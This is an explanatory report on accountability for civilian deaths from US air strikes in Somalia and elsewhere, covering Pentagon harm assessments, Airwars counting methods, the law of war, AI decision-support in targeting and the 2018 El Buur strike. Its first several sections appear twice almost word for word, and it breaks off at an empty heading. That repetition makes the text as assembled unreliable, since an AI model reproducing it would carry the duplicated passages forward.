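# Accountability for civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes in states that cannot investigate them

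## How strike deaths are counted and investigated, and what AI does in targeting

Since the early 2000s, foreign air forces have bombed targets in Somalia, Yemen, Libya, Iraq and elsewhere, mostly in pursuit of armed groups, and some of those strikes have killed civilians. The places they bomb often have no working police, no forensic laboratory and no government that could make a foreign military open its records. These militaries have begun to use artificial intelligence to sift surveillance data and suggest targets, so a civilian death there now raises the question of what part software played, as well as who died and who fired.

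Getting from a death to a remedy takes three steps. First, someone has to detect the harm by learning that people died, who they were and whether they were civilians. Second, someone has to attribute it by establishing which armed force caused it. Third, the victims or their government have to obtain redress, which can include acknowledgement, explanation, compensation and punishment.

Detecting civilian harm depends on relatives and medics who can talk, an investigator who can reach the site, and photographs of the damage or, failing that, satellite images. Attributing a strike depends on physical traces and records. Bomb or missile fragments can point to a manufacturer and so narrow the list of air forces, and the attacker's own strike log can establish whether it carried out the strike, if it is willing to search the log. Redress requires a forum, such as a court, a claims office or a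 government willing to take up the case. It usually also requires the target file, which contains the intelligence, imagery, software outputs and approvals behind the strike. Unless insiders talk, this file is also the only way to learn whether and how AI shaped the choice of target. Fragments reveal little about this, because software that nominates a building runs in a command centre and leaves no mark on the bomb.

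Low-capacity states lack the territorial control, forensic means or leverage to do this work, and what they lack varies from place to place. In southern Somalia, the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab holds much of the countryside, so government investigators cannot safely visit strike sites. In northern Yemen, the Houthi movement controls the ground and can photograph strike sites, but it cannot make Washington hand over its files. Its casualty figures are also easy to dismiss because it is a party to the war.

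Somalia's government also asked for the strikes. Capital FM (2025), a Kenyan broadcaster, reported that General Michael Langley, then head of US Africa Command (AFRICOM), told journalists his forces had carried out more than 25 strikes that year at the government's request. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026) describes a February attack as carried out "in coordination with" the same government, and withholds all details of units and assets. The government's consent removes the objection that the strikes breach Somali sovereignty, but it cannot make an unlawful attack on civilians lawful. The government is best placed to raise that point, but it has little wish to complain about foreign aircraft it relies on to hold off an insurgency.

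### How a military assesses its own strikes

A civilian harm assessment is a military's internal review of whether its own operation killed or injured civilians. The American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that applies to all the regional commands, including AFRICOM and Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East. But during 2025 the Pentagon cut the centre that supports this work from 40 staff to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

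An assessment starts with a report. Some reports come from inside the military, as when a pilot or imagery analyst notices a civilian in the rubble, or the damage check after a strike turns up something planners did not expect. Others come from relatives, journalists, rights groups or social media, and AFRICOM has a web form for submitting them. Before going further, the cell that handles reports needs the date, time and specific location, some indication that people were harmed, and some indication that a US operation may have been the cause. If any of this is missing, staff should go back to the source where feasible.

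Reviewers, who must not have taken part in the event, then search the military's own records for any US operation that could fit the report, using a wide enough window of time and distance. If they find none, they can recommend ending the review. A family that gives the wrong day, or a village name that maps spell differently, could lose its claim before anyone has considered whether people died.

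If there is a match, assessors collect what evidence they reasonably can and apply the "more likely than not" standard. Written as a probability, the test is

P(a US operation harmed civilians | information available at the time) > 0.5

Defense officials described the standard for accepting a report of civilian harm as a 51 per cent threshold, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study that Congress had required. The 2023 instruction is, if anything, slightly more lenient. A report passes if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and the other information gives no greater reason to believe they did not. Read literally, this means a report passes even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Assessors do not need imagery to accept a report.

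A commander approves the result, and the command must reopen the case if new information could change it. AFRICOM has done this at least once, raising the acknowledged toll of a strike from two civilians to three in its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report*. A finding of civilian harm is not an admission of illegality, and the instruction gives victims no right enforceable in court.

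The totals in the U.S. Department of Defense's *CY2023 Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with U.S. Military Operations* include only cases that passed the test. In AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Quarterly Report; 3rd Quarter, 2021* (2021), "unsubstantiated" means that there was too little information to validate the report, not that nobody died. Suppose a command receives ten reports and correctly rates each as 40 per cent likely to be true. On average four of them are true, but the official count is zero. If each is 60 per cent likely to be true, the official count is ten, but on average only six are true. Where the attacker has no troops on the ground, evidence is usually thin, so I expect undercounting to outweigh overcounting.

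## How strike deaths are counted and investigated, and what AI does in targeting

Since the early 2000s, foreign air forces have bombed targets in Somalia, Yemen, Libya, Iraq and elsewhere, mostly in pursuit of armed groups, and some of those strikes have killed civilians. These places often have no working police, no forensic laboratory and no government that could make a foreign military open its records. The militaries carrying out the strikes have begun to use artificial intelligence to sift surveillance data and suggest targets. Investigating a civilian death there now also involves asking what part software played, in addition to who died and who fired.

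Getting from a death to a remedy takes three steps. Someone must first detect the harm, which means learning that people died, who they were and whether they were civilians. Someone must then attribute the harm to the armed force that caused it. Finally, the victims or their government must obtain redress, which covers acknowledgement, explanation, compensation and punishment.

Detecting civilian harm depends on relatives and medics who can talk, an investigator who can reach the site, and photographs of the damage or, failing that, satellite images. Fragments of a bomb or missile can help attribute a strike by pointing to a manufacturer, which narrows the list of air forces. The attacker's own strike log can confirm who was responsible, if the attacker will search it. Redress needs a forum, such as a court, a claims office or a government willing to take up the case. It usually also needs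 the target file, which contains the intelligence, imagery, software outputs and approvals behind the strike. Unless insiders talk, the target file is also the only place to learn whether and how software shaped the choice of target. Fragments are little help with this because software that nominates a building runs in a command centre and leaves no mark on the bomb.

A low-capacity state lacks the territorial control, forensic means or leverage to do this work, and what is missing varies from place to place. In southern Somalia, the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab holds much of the countryside, so government investigators cannot safely visit strike sites. In northern Yemen, the Houthi movement controls the ground and can photograph strike sites, but it cannot make the United States hand over its files. Its casualty figures are also easy to dismiss because it is a party to the war.

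Somalia's government also asked for the strikes. General Michael Langley, then head of US Africa Command (AFRICOM), told journalists that his forces had carried out more than 25 that year at its request, according to the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM (2025). AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026) describes a February attack as taking place "in coordination with" the same government, and withholds details of units and assets. The government's consent answers the objection that the strikes breach Somali sovereignty, but it cannot make an unlawful attack on civilians lawful. Although the government is best placed to object to such an attack, it has little wish to complain about foreign aircraft that it relies on to hold off an insurgency.

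### How a military assesses its own strikes

A civilian harm assessment is a military's internal review of whether its own operation killed or injured civilians. The U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that applies to all the regional commands, including AFRICOM and Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East. But during 2025 the Pentagon cut the centre that supports this work from 40 staff to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

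An assessment starts with a report. Some reports come from inside the military, as when a pilot or imagery analyst notices a civilian in the rubble, or the damage check after a strike finds something planners did not expect. Others come from relatives, journalists, rights groups or social media, and AFRICOM keeps a web form for them. Before it can proceed, the cell that handles reports needs the date, time and specific location, some indication that people were harmed, and some indication that a US operation may have been the cause. If any of this is missing, staff should go back to the source where practicable.

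Reviewers, who must not have taken part in the event, then check the report against the military's own records. They look for any US operation that could fit the report, using a suitably wide window of time and distance. If they find none, they can recommend stopping there. A family that gives the wrong day, or a village name that maps spell differently, could lose its claim before anyone has considered whether people died.

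If there is a match, assessors collect what evidence they reasonably can and apply the "more likely than not" standard. Written as a probability, the test is

P(a US operation harmed civilians | information available at the time) > 0.5

In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND Corporation study required by Congress, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) write that defense officials described the standard for accepting a report of civilian harm as a 51 per cent threshold. The 2023 instruction is, if anything, slightly more generous. A report passes if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and the other information gives no greater reason to believe the opposite. On a literal reading, a report therefore passes even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Assessors do not need imagery to accept a report.

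A commander approves the result, and the command must reopen the case if new information could change that result. AFRICOM has done this at least once, raising the acknowledged toll of a strike from two civilians to three in its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report*. A finding of civilian harm is not an admission that the strike was illegal, and the instruction gives victims no rights they can enforce in court.

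The totals in the U.S. Department of Defense's *CY2023 Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with U.S. Military Operations* include only reports that passed the test. Reports that fail may still be true. In AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Quarterly Report; 3rd Quarter, 2021* (2021), "unsubstantiated" means that there was too little information to validate the report, not that nobody died. Suppose a command receives ten reports and correctly rates each as 40 per cent likely to be true. On average four of them are true, but the official count is zero. If each were 60 per cent likely to be true, the official count would be ten, although on average only six would be true. Evidence is usually thin where the attacker has no troops on the ground, so undercounting is the more likely error there.

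Commands have also tended to apply a stricter test than the written one. McNerney and colleagues reviewed a set of assessments and found that when a strike had hit a building and the military's own footage showed no civilians, the command often closed the case as not credible, even though cameras cannot see people under a roof. In March 2017 US forces struck a school in the Raqqa area of Syria that they believed held 30 fighters of the Islamic State group (ISIS), and the command rejected the first reports of civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military changed its finding after Human Rights Watch passed on the evidence. AI is not known to have played a role in that strike.

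In 19 of 21 cases from Afghanistan in 2010, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties that the video assessment had missed. These were all cases that someone had looked into, so the rate for all strikes may differ. A Joint Staff review of the war against ISIS found that military sources had picked up all but 23 of 191 credible incidents, yet outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. The military is good at noticing a few people in the open or in a vehicle but often misses large numbers of people inside a house.

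The strike log has gaps too. Staff type some entries by hand, and self-defence strikes have less documentation than planned ones. When one system for storing strike video replaced another, an official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the database.

Witnesses could fill some of these gaps, but commands seldom ask them. AFRICOM tracked 14 allegations in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible, and The Intercept (2019) found no sign in the command's summary that anyone had interviewed witnesses or relatives. During the war against ISIS, the US-led coalition asked Airwars, a UK-based non-profit that records civilian harm from air strikes, for coordinates and other details. Airwars later learned from military documents that in many cases nothing had come of its answers, as it recounted in *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths went nowhere* (Responsible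 Statecraft, 2022).

The totals also depend on who counts as a civilian and which strikes are included. AFRICOM counts as a combatant anyone who is "formally or functionally" part of an armed group in the fighting, and it uses classified intelligence to decide who fits. A relative who says that a dead man was a farmer cannot see or rebut that intelligence. The Pentagon's figure of 153 civilians killed in 2025 leaves out everyone who died in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

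### How outside monitors count

An independent count is a tally of deaths that a monitor, journalists or a rights group compiles from testimony, local media, images and records. Airwars works incident by incident. Its researchers read local-language news and social media every day, archive what they find, and put all accounts of the same event into one file. They then try to fix the location, compare the event with what militaries have announced, and give it a grade. The five main grades in Airwars' *Methodology* come down to this:

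- Confirmed: a specific force has accepted responsibility for the deaths or injuries.
- Fair: two or more credible sources report civilian casualties, and the force in question acted, or probably acted, nearby on that date.
- Weak: a single source reports the casualties, often with details of the victims, and there was a known strike nearby.
- Contested: sources blame different forces.
- Discounted: the evidence indicates that the dead were combatants, that someone else was responsible, or that no civilians came to harm.

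The label "confirmed" is slightly misleading, because it means the attacker has admitted the incident. Until then, an incident with twenty named victims, photographs and several witnesses stays at "fair", the second grade. If a force admits little, most of the well-documented incidents attributed to it will be graded "fair".

Airwars also records a minimum and maximum death toll for each incident. Under the rules in its *Methodology note* (2023), written for Gaza, researchers take the latest figure from each separate source. If a hospital first reports five dead and later ten, while a local news page reports seven, the range is 7–10. Airwars presumes that the dead were civilians unless a source indicates otherwise. If sources disagree about whether they were civilians, the minimums for both civilians and fighters drop to zero. Researchers do not count people missing under rubble until a source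 states that they died.

Adding up the minimums and maximums gives campaign totals, such as the 91–167 civilian deaths in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. US forces have confirmed five. The range shows only how far the sources differ, so it is not a confidence interval. The true number could fall outside it if every source missed the same family or copied the same inflated claim.

Independent counts miss deaths that nobody posts about, which is a serious problem in areas under an armed group's control and in short, intense campaigns. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* discusses this difficulty. Independent counts can also include a fighter as a civilian when his relatives or his group describe him as one, and Airwars accepts sources of any political affiliation. They can also attribute strikes to the wrong air force. Airwars added an "International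 Forces (Unknown)" category for Somalia in 2024, after Turkey and other partners had become involved there. The same grade can also require different evidence in different wars. In Gaza, local sources rarely name the attacker, so one source that does is enough for a "fair" grade if the casualties are otherwise well reported.

The two methods can produce very different counts. For Syria in 2019, the Pentagon counted 21 civilian deaths from US operations, while the outside estimates that McNerney and colleagues collected ranged from 490 to 1,118. For Afghanistan the same year, the figures were 108 and 559. The comparison does not link any of these deaths to AI. AFRICOM attributes such differences partly to classified intelligence that monitors cannot see. That may well be right in a given case, though outsiders cannot check it. But the strike videos from Afghanistan and the Raqqa school are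 reasons to doubt that secret information usually makes the military's count more accurate.

### What the law requires

The law of war binds every party to an armed conflict. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. All three rules depend on what the attacker knew or should have found out beforehand, so a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation. Without the target file, victims can rarely prove that an attack was unlawful, even when they can prove that it killed a child.

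States must investigate war crimes their own forces may have committed, and prosecute where the evidence supports it. Civilian harm assessments are separate from these investigations, and the United States treats them as policy rather than a legal duty. Assessors who find credible information about a possible violation must report it up the chain of command for separate action.

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the conduct of the state, so the use of software does not change which state is responsible for a strike. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to autonomous cyber weapons and concludes that attribution to the state does not depend on who or what carried out the act. The same reasoning covers a bomb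 that a person dropped on a computer's recommendation.

Individual guilt is much harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. Software cannot form an intent, and an officer who sincerely believed a false output did not intend to kill civilians. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent, and the International Criminal Court's statute extends this to commanders who "should have known". But Malik and colleagues point to the *Blaškić* judgment, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard under its own statute and held that awareness of a low risk was not enough. A commander who knows that a targeting system sometimes errs may therefore be safe from prosecution. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the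 state liable even if no one is guilty of a crime.

Victims can receive money by two legal routes. Reparation is what a state owes for an unlawful act. Traditionally the injured state makes the claim, which leaves victims without recourse if their government consented to the strikes or has no leverage. An ex gratia payment is money that a military gives without admitting legal liability. It can arrive faster because nobody has to prove a violation, but the military decides whether to pay and how much.

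### Where software enters a strike decision

Much public debate about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The software in most reports about recent air campaigns is instead AI decision support, which finds, ranks or recommends targets for people, who then decide on the strike. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, using a targeting cycle of four phases.

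| Phase | What the force decides | Where decision-support software can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | What the campaign should achieve | Wargames and forecasts; direct use is mostly an aspiration |
| Target identification | Who or what goes on the list, and which weapon to use | Nominating and ranking targets, suggesting munitions, estimating civilian harm |
| Mission execution | Whether to attack now | Tracking the target, alerting operators to its location, showing which weapons are available |
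| Assessment | Whether the attack worked | Judging damage from images |

Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support software can appear in any phase, and several programs may contribute to one strike. *Stop Saying “AI”*, a 2026 paper on military uses of the technology, separates software for intelligence processing from software for target nomination. An image detector that labels a lorry as military processes intelligence, and a program that puts the lorry on a strike list nominates a target. An error in the detector may pass through several analysts before it reaches a list, and by then the people approving the strike may not know that the label came from a machine.

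Software can also contribute to a death without suggesting the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, a program from the American company Palantir with optional AI that looks for civilians near a planned strike. The user confirms or rejects each detection. This may well save lives, but if the AI overlooks a family indoors, the user has no detection to review and the planner may be reassured. The speed of such tools gets more publicity than their accuracy. The Intercept reported from a Pentagon document that an AI assistant for assessing the civilian environment cut the time needed by 97 per cent in a US Army exercise, but gave no figure for how often its assessments were right.

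The assessment phase deserves more attention than it gets, because its findings are among the first evidence a civilian harm cell sees. If software trained on overhead images judges the damage, it will have the same difficulty seeing what is under roofs that misled human analysts in Afghanistan and Syria.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. Decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts its false output and acts on it. That person is in principle a safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can lead them to simply approve the output. Whether a system acts autonomously or supports a human decision can also depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an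 automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

Blanchard and Bruun argue that reducing the risk with decision-support software depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. An approval in a strike log shows that a person agreed to the attack, but not whether they could have challenged the software, how long they looked, or whether they would have picked the same building on their own.

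## Somalia, 2018: the El Buur strike and two sets of numbers

On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike near El Buur, a town in central Somalia, killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. The public knows far more about this strike than about most because The Intercept sued for the military's investigation file, the first on a US drone strike in Africa to become public. Nobody has reported that AI contributed to the strike. The errors in the file were made by people watching live video, and it still took outsiders more than five years to learn of them.

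### What the crew saw

Luul was on her way to visit her brother Qasim Dahir Mohamed and meet his children. She could not reach him by phone, so she took a lift with some men in a maroon Toyota pickup. Qasim passed the pickup on the road and noticed Luul in the passenger seat with Mariam on her lap. The Intercept reconstructed the day from the file and from interviews with relatives, in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center (2023) republished.

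A US Special Operations task force was watching the same vehicle by drone. Its analysts logged each "ADM", or adult male, who got in or out, and argued about whether the pickup held four people or five. After the strike, their most experienced analyst went through the footage several times and counted six. Three Somali government sources said there had been seven.

The first attack hit the pickup. The crew then saw what they took to be a single survivor running away and fired again seconds later. The runner was Luul, with Mariam. Qasim found their bodies about 60 metres from the truck. He also found five dead men, four inside the truck and one on the ground beside it.

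A vehicle roof might explain why analysts missed a passenger, but Luul died in the open. She was wearing a green jilbab, a loose garment that covers everything except the face, hands and feet. A drone analyst who served in Somalia that year told The Intercept that men there often wear a dress-like garment too, but that the difference is plain in daylight. Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time of the strike, said policy required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt, and wondered why the crew had not reassessed this before the second shot.

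In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia. The Biden administration later reviewed them and found that commanders in some countries had reportedly applied the near-certainty standard only to women and children, and a lower standard to men. If Somalia was among those countries, logging Luul as an "adult male" also took away the stronger protection she was due.

The task force investigated itself, and its investigating officer found that the unit had killed a woman and a child. He called time "the biggest factor" in the misidentification. The crew had felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible, for reasons not given in the unredacted pages. The crew's senior analyst had eight years' experience of drone video and its youngest member had six months. According to the officer, some members had none, and nobody tracked how long each person had worked on the region.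 He recommended that senior analysts remind their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed, but nothing indicates that anyone adopted this.

He nevertheless concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement and that nothing in the strike procedures had caused the mistake. That is hard to reconcile with his other findings. If the procedures let an inexperienced crew fire in a hurry at someone it had not identified, they look like part of the cause. Nobody faced a penalty. The same arrangement would break the Pentagon's 2023 rules.

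### A finding that stopped halfway

On 2 April 2018 AFRICOM announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. Somali media immediately contradicted this. The command had received an allegation of civilian deaths but judged it not credible, according to Citizen Digital's *US Acknowledges 2 Civilians Killed in 2018 Somalia Airstrike*. About a week later the unit that carried out the strike received new information and reopened the case. After some weeks it decided that the claim was likely true, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Acknowledges Civilians Killed in April 2018 Somalia Strike* recounts.

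The finding then went no further for almost a year. AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* (2019) attributes the delay to a "reporting error". AFRICOM's headquarters learned of the result on 30 March 2019 and published it on 5 April. In the meantime, senior officers assured Congress and journalists that US forces had caused no civilian casualties anywhere in Africa.

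AFRICOM found the mistake because its commander had ordered a review of all strikes in Somalia since 2017. He cited the rising number of strikes and continued interest from Congress and Amnesty International. AFRICOM added that El Buur was not among the allegations in Amnesty's March 2019 report. Amnesty answered that it had interviewed witnesses and survivors of 15 strikes, including this one, and that its research indicated civilians had died. Both statements can be true, since Amnesty's published findings of civilian deaths concerned only five strikes.

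Outside pressure worked in this case because the review could uncover an existing internal finding. If the unit had not revised its first assessment, headquarters would probably have found a file that recorded no civilian harm.

Even the 2019 admission was incomplete. After civil society groups sent AFRICOM more information, the command opened a new investigation, in which assessors re-examined the strike footage with new methods and interviewed more people. AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Report; 2nd Quarter, FY2025*, published in August 2025, reports that a third civilian, whose death the command had not known of before, had more likely than not been killed. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes him as a teenage male.

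AFRICOM has not named the third civilian, saying it is withholding details to protect surviving relatives. The most likely match is Yusuf Dahir Ali, the young man Qasim found beside the truck. Somali officials told The Intercept that he was a student travelling home from Mogadishu for the holidays, although they gave his age as 20. The third civilian death also settles the earlier dispute about the passengers. AFRICOM first reported five deaths, then in 2019 reported six, four militants and two civilians. A third civilian brings the total to seven, the number Somali sources had given all along.

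### What the family asked for and received

When AFRICOM admitted the deaths in April 2019, its director of operations said the command was working with the US embassy on possible restitution. Luul's brother Abubakar wrote to Somalia's Ministry of Justice on 12 April to ask for help. Four days later he wrote to AFRICOM through its website, thanked it for the acknowledgement and asked for restitution. When AFRICOM opened an online portal for casualty claims, he used that too. The investigating officer had doubted that anyone would ever learn the victims' identities, but AFRICOM had heard from their family in April 2019. By late 2023 nobody had replied to Abubakar.

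The family wanted compensation and a face-to-face explanation of what had happened. The Intercept's *Advocates Demand Compensation for U.S. Drone Strike Victims in Somalia* (2023) reports that 14 Somali and 10 international organisations wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, in support. Asked about an apology and payment, the Pentagon said it had nothing to provide "right now". Five members of Congress took up the case in 2024.

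Al Jazeera's *‘Killed us twice’* describes AFRICOM's 2025 reply, in letters that admit to killing civilians but refuse a condolence payment. Hūmānus, a rights group that represents two of the families, called the response "a profound injustice", according to Common Dreams. After seven years, Luul's family had an acknowledgement and condolences but no money. The fullest explanation the family has seen came from a journalist who brought the investigation file to Mogadishu.

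Lack of money does not explain the refusal. Garowe Online's *US fails to compensate victims of drone strikes in Somalia* reports that Congress sets aside about $3 million a year for ex gratia payments, a total of $15 million from 2020 to 2024. The Intercept (2024) reported that the Pentagon made no such payments anywhere in 2022. There is no evidence that any family in Somalia has ever received one. VICE World News (2021) spoke to three of the four families whose relatives' deaths the US military had admitted by then, and none had received a payment or heard from the US government.

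The rules on ex gratia payments may help to explain this, though AFRICOM has not published its reasons. Under Department of War policy, these payments express sympathy or goodwill and support the mission, and are not meant to compensate a family for its loss. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American soldiers lived among the people they might pay, so goodwill had military value. Few American soldiers are in al-Shabaab's part of Somalia to benefit from it.

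Difficulty reaching the family is a weaker explanation. Joanna Naples-Mitchell, a lawyer who helps survivors of US strikes apply for payments, pointed out that this family has an English-speaking member in Mogadishu.

AFRICOM notified the Somali government of the two deaths in 2019, but the relatives told VICE that they had never heard from that government either. According to Type Investigations (2019), an adviser to the president at the time said that he had given the Pentagon a "blank check" on where and when to strike. AFRICOM maintains that it coordinates strikes with the government.

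### The two totals

When Airwars published its first count for Somalia in February 2020, El Buur was the only strike there for which AFRICOM had admitted civilian deaths. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* compares the two deaths AFRICOM had admitted since 2007 with the 71 to 139 that Airwars counted in 31 incidents it graded "confirmed" or "fair". Those 31 were among 61 incidents in which someone had alleged civilian harm.

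Independent monitors disagreed with each other too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose Somalia data Airwars took over, had estimated 10 to 58 deaths. Airwars attributed its higher estimate to new documents and a wider focus on ground operations with Somali troops. Scope therefore also explains part of the gap with AFRICOM. The two allegations from 2018 that AFRICOM judged credible but never disclosed both came from joint ground operations. In one, local media reported that five children and a teacher had died in a raid on an Islamic school, and AFRICOM blamed al-Shabaab for using human shields. In the other, a woman was shot in the arm during a firefight between Kenyan troops and al-Shabaab, and US forces said they had not fired. The Pentagon's annual report now covers only casualties from weapons that US forces operate, which would leave out many deaths in such raids.

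The official total rose to five deaths by 2021, and the third El Buur victim makes six. Airwars' archive still compares its own count of 91 to 167 deaths with the official five. Breaking down Airwars' count by grade shows how much of the difference depends on the evidence a reader accepts. Each row of the table below adds one more grade, and the last column subtracts the five deaths the US had confirmed.

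| Grades included | Incidents | Civilian deaths | Deaths beyond the US figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed and fair | 37 | 91–167 | 86–162 |
| Plus weak | 62 | 180–265 | 175–260 |
| Plus contested | 85 | 233–387 | 228–382 |
| Plus discounted | 99 | 244–407 | 239–402 |

The grades do not overlap. Airwars separately publishes a total for all allegations, 244 to 407 deaths in 99 incidents, and the four grades add up to exactly those numbers. Adding them up would not show whether researchers had mistakenly recorded one event as two incidents.

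The last row is only a check, because Airwars rejects the discounted claims. With all other incidents included, the gap between Airwars' count and the US figure is 228 to 382 deaths. Leaving out the weak and contested incidents removes 142 to 220 of these deaths, about 60 per cent, and leaves a gap of 86 to 162. At this strictest independent grade, Airwars' count is still 18 to 33 times the US figure.

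The stricter figure could still be too high. If only a quarter of the 86 to 162 disputed deaths were really civilians killed by US forces, the true toll would be about 27 to 46, including the five in the official figure. That is still five to nine times the official figure, which could be right only if essentially all of the unadmitted "fair" incidents were wrong.

Airwars' count of 91 to 167 deaths includes 25 to 28 children and 14 or 15 women. Even if every man in the count was a fighter, these 39 to 43 women and children would be civilians, except for any teenagers or women who had joined al-Shabaab. To dispute those civilian deaths, AFRICOM would generally have to show that they did not happen or that somebody else caused them.

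### Why AFRICOM rejects claims

AFRICOM cites al-Shabaab's control over what local people can say, as well as its own classified intelligence. A spokesman, Colonel Karns, wrote in 2020 that the group "blends into communities to create fear & intimidate local populations" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2020). General Stephen Townsend, who led AFRICOM in 2020, had earlier accused Airwars of making assertions that were "often unsupported by fact" and that strengthened ISIS, though he was writing about Iraq and Syria.

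The concern about al-Shabaab is reasonable, because the group benefits from stories of dead farmers and witnesses who contradict it take a risk. But its control of information also hides deaths. Around El Buur it makes the phone company suspend service to stop informants, and it restricts internet use in its territory, as *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* notes. Distrust of al-Shabaab is therefore a reason to widen the range of estimated deaths in both directions, and does not support a figure near zero.

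AFRICOM's use of the argument is more doubtful. On 2 August 2018 it struck a vehicle northwest of Mogadishu and reported killing four "terrorists". Amnesty interviewed seven people, including witnesses, and concluded that three of the dead were civilians, a businessman and two well-diggers. The Intercept found that AFRICOM's written reply to Amnesty did not address the interviews, only a story on a Somali website that the command considers sympathetic to al-Shabaab. AFRICOM's internal notes recorded that two of the four men appeared to be armed and that "circumstantial factors" linked three of them to the group. The notes did not explain why the fourth man counted as a terrorist.

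Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until 2017, said that the military treated all men of fighting age as legitimate targets if it saw them with suspected al-Shabaab members in the group's territory. AFRICOM disputed this but declined, for security reasons, to describe the standard it uses. If Bolduc is right, the official count of civilian deaths could never include many of the men whom Airwars lists as civilians, however good the evidence that they died.

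AFRICOM also said that it did not interview victims or witnesses partly because it lacked access to al-Shabaab strongholds, and that it could assess claims by other means. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, and Columbia Law School examined AFRICOM's handling of 37 reports from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 and found no interviews with civilian witnesses. Lack of access makes it hard to visit a strike site, but it is less of an obstacle to interviewing people, since Amnesty spoke to 150 for its Somalia research and The Intercept met Luul's relatives in the capital.

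Without interviews, AFRICOM relies heavily on its own video. Its second admission, which PBS reported, concerned two deaths and three injuries. General William Gayler explained that footage showed someone carrying an apparent civilian away from the site. The command could not see the other four casualties, but having accepted one, it saw no reason to dispute the rest. That was a fair way to treat the local account, but it suggests that AFRICOM might not have accepted an equally accurate account if the camera had been pointing elsewhere.

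El Buur is the only case in which outsiders can compare AFRICOM's rejection of a claim with the file behind it. The first local reports were right, and AFRICOM was wrong to dismiss them. Airwars' entry for the strike listed two men as alleged civilian victims in 2020, five years before AFRICOM accepted one more death. One case cannot show how often AFRICOM is wrong, especially one that became public because of a mistake. But nobody has been able to make the same comparison for a claim that AFRICOM still rejects.

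Neither total is up to date with the present campaign. Sampson (2026) reported in Army Times that AFRICOM carried out 124 strikes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024. AFRICOM had carried out at least 104 more in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The command stopped publishing casualty estimates during 2025. Airwars' archive lists 302 declared US actions since 2007. In 2024, Garowe Online had already put the total at 288 attacks, so the archive can include only a small share of the 2025 strikes.

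AFRICOM handled six reports of civilian harm in 2025, including two carried over from 2024. Of the six, two came from civil society groups through the portal and four from open sources, so none came from its own forces. AFRICOM accepted the report of the third death at El Buur and rejected two others. The remaining three were still open when the Department of War reported in August 2026.

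## Somalia, 2025: the Jamaame strikes

Jamaame is a town in southern Somalia, about 50 km north-east of the port of Kismayo, in territory that al-Shabaab has long held. On 15 November 2025, while Somali troops were attacking the group's positions in the district, bombs and mortar shells hit homes and a Qur'an school there. A Guardian investigation published in June 2026 reported that at least 12 civilians were killed, eight of them children. US Africa Command had announced air strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November. It has since reviewed the incident and concluded that the evidence does not show that its aircraft "more likely than not" caused the civilian harm. Nobody has publicly reported that AI was used in the strikes.

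### What residents saw

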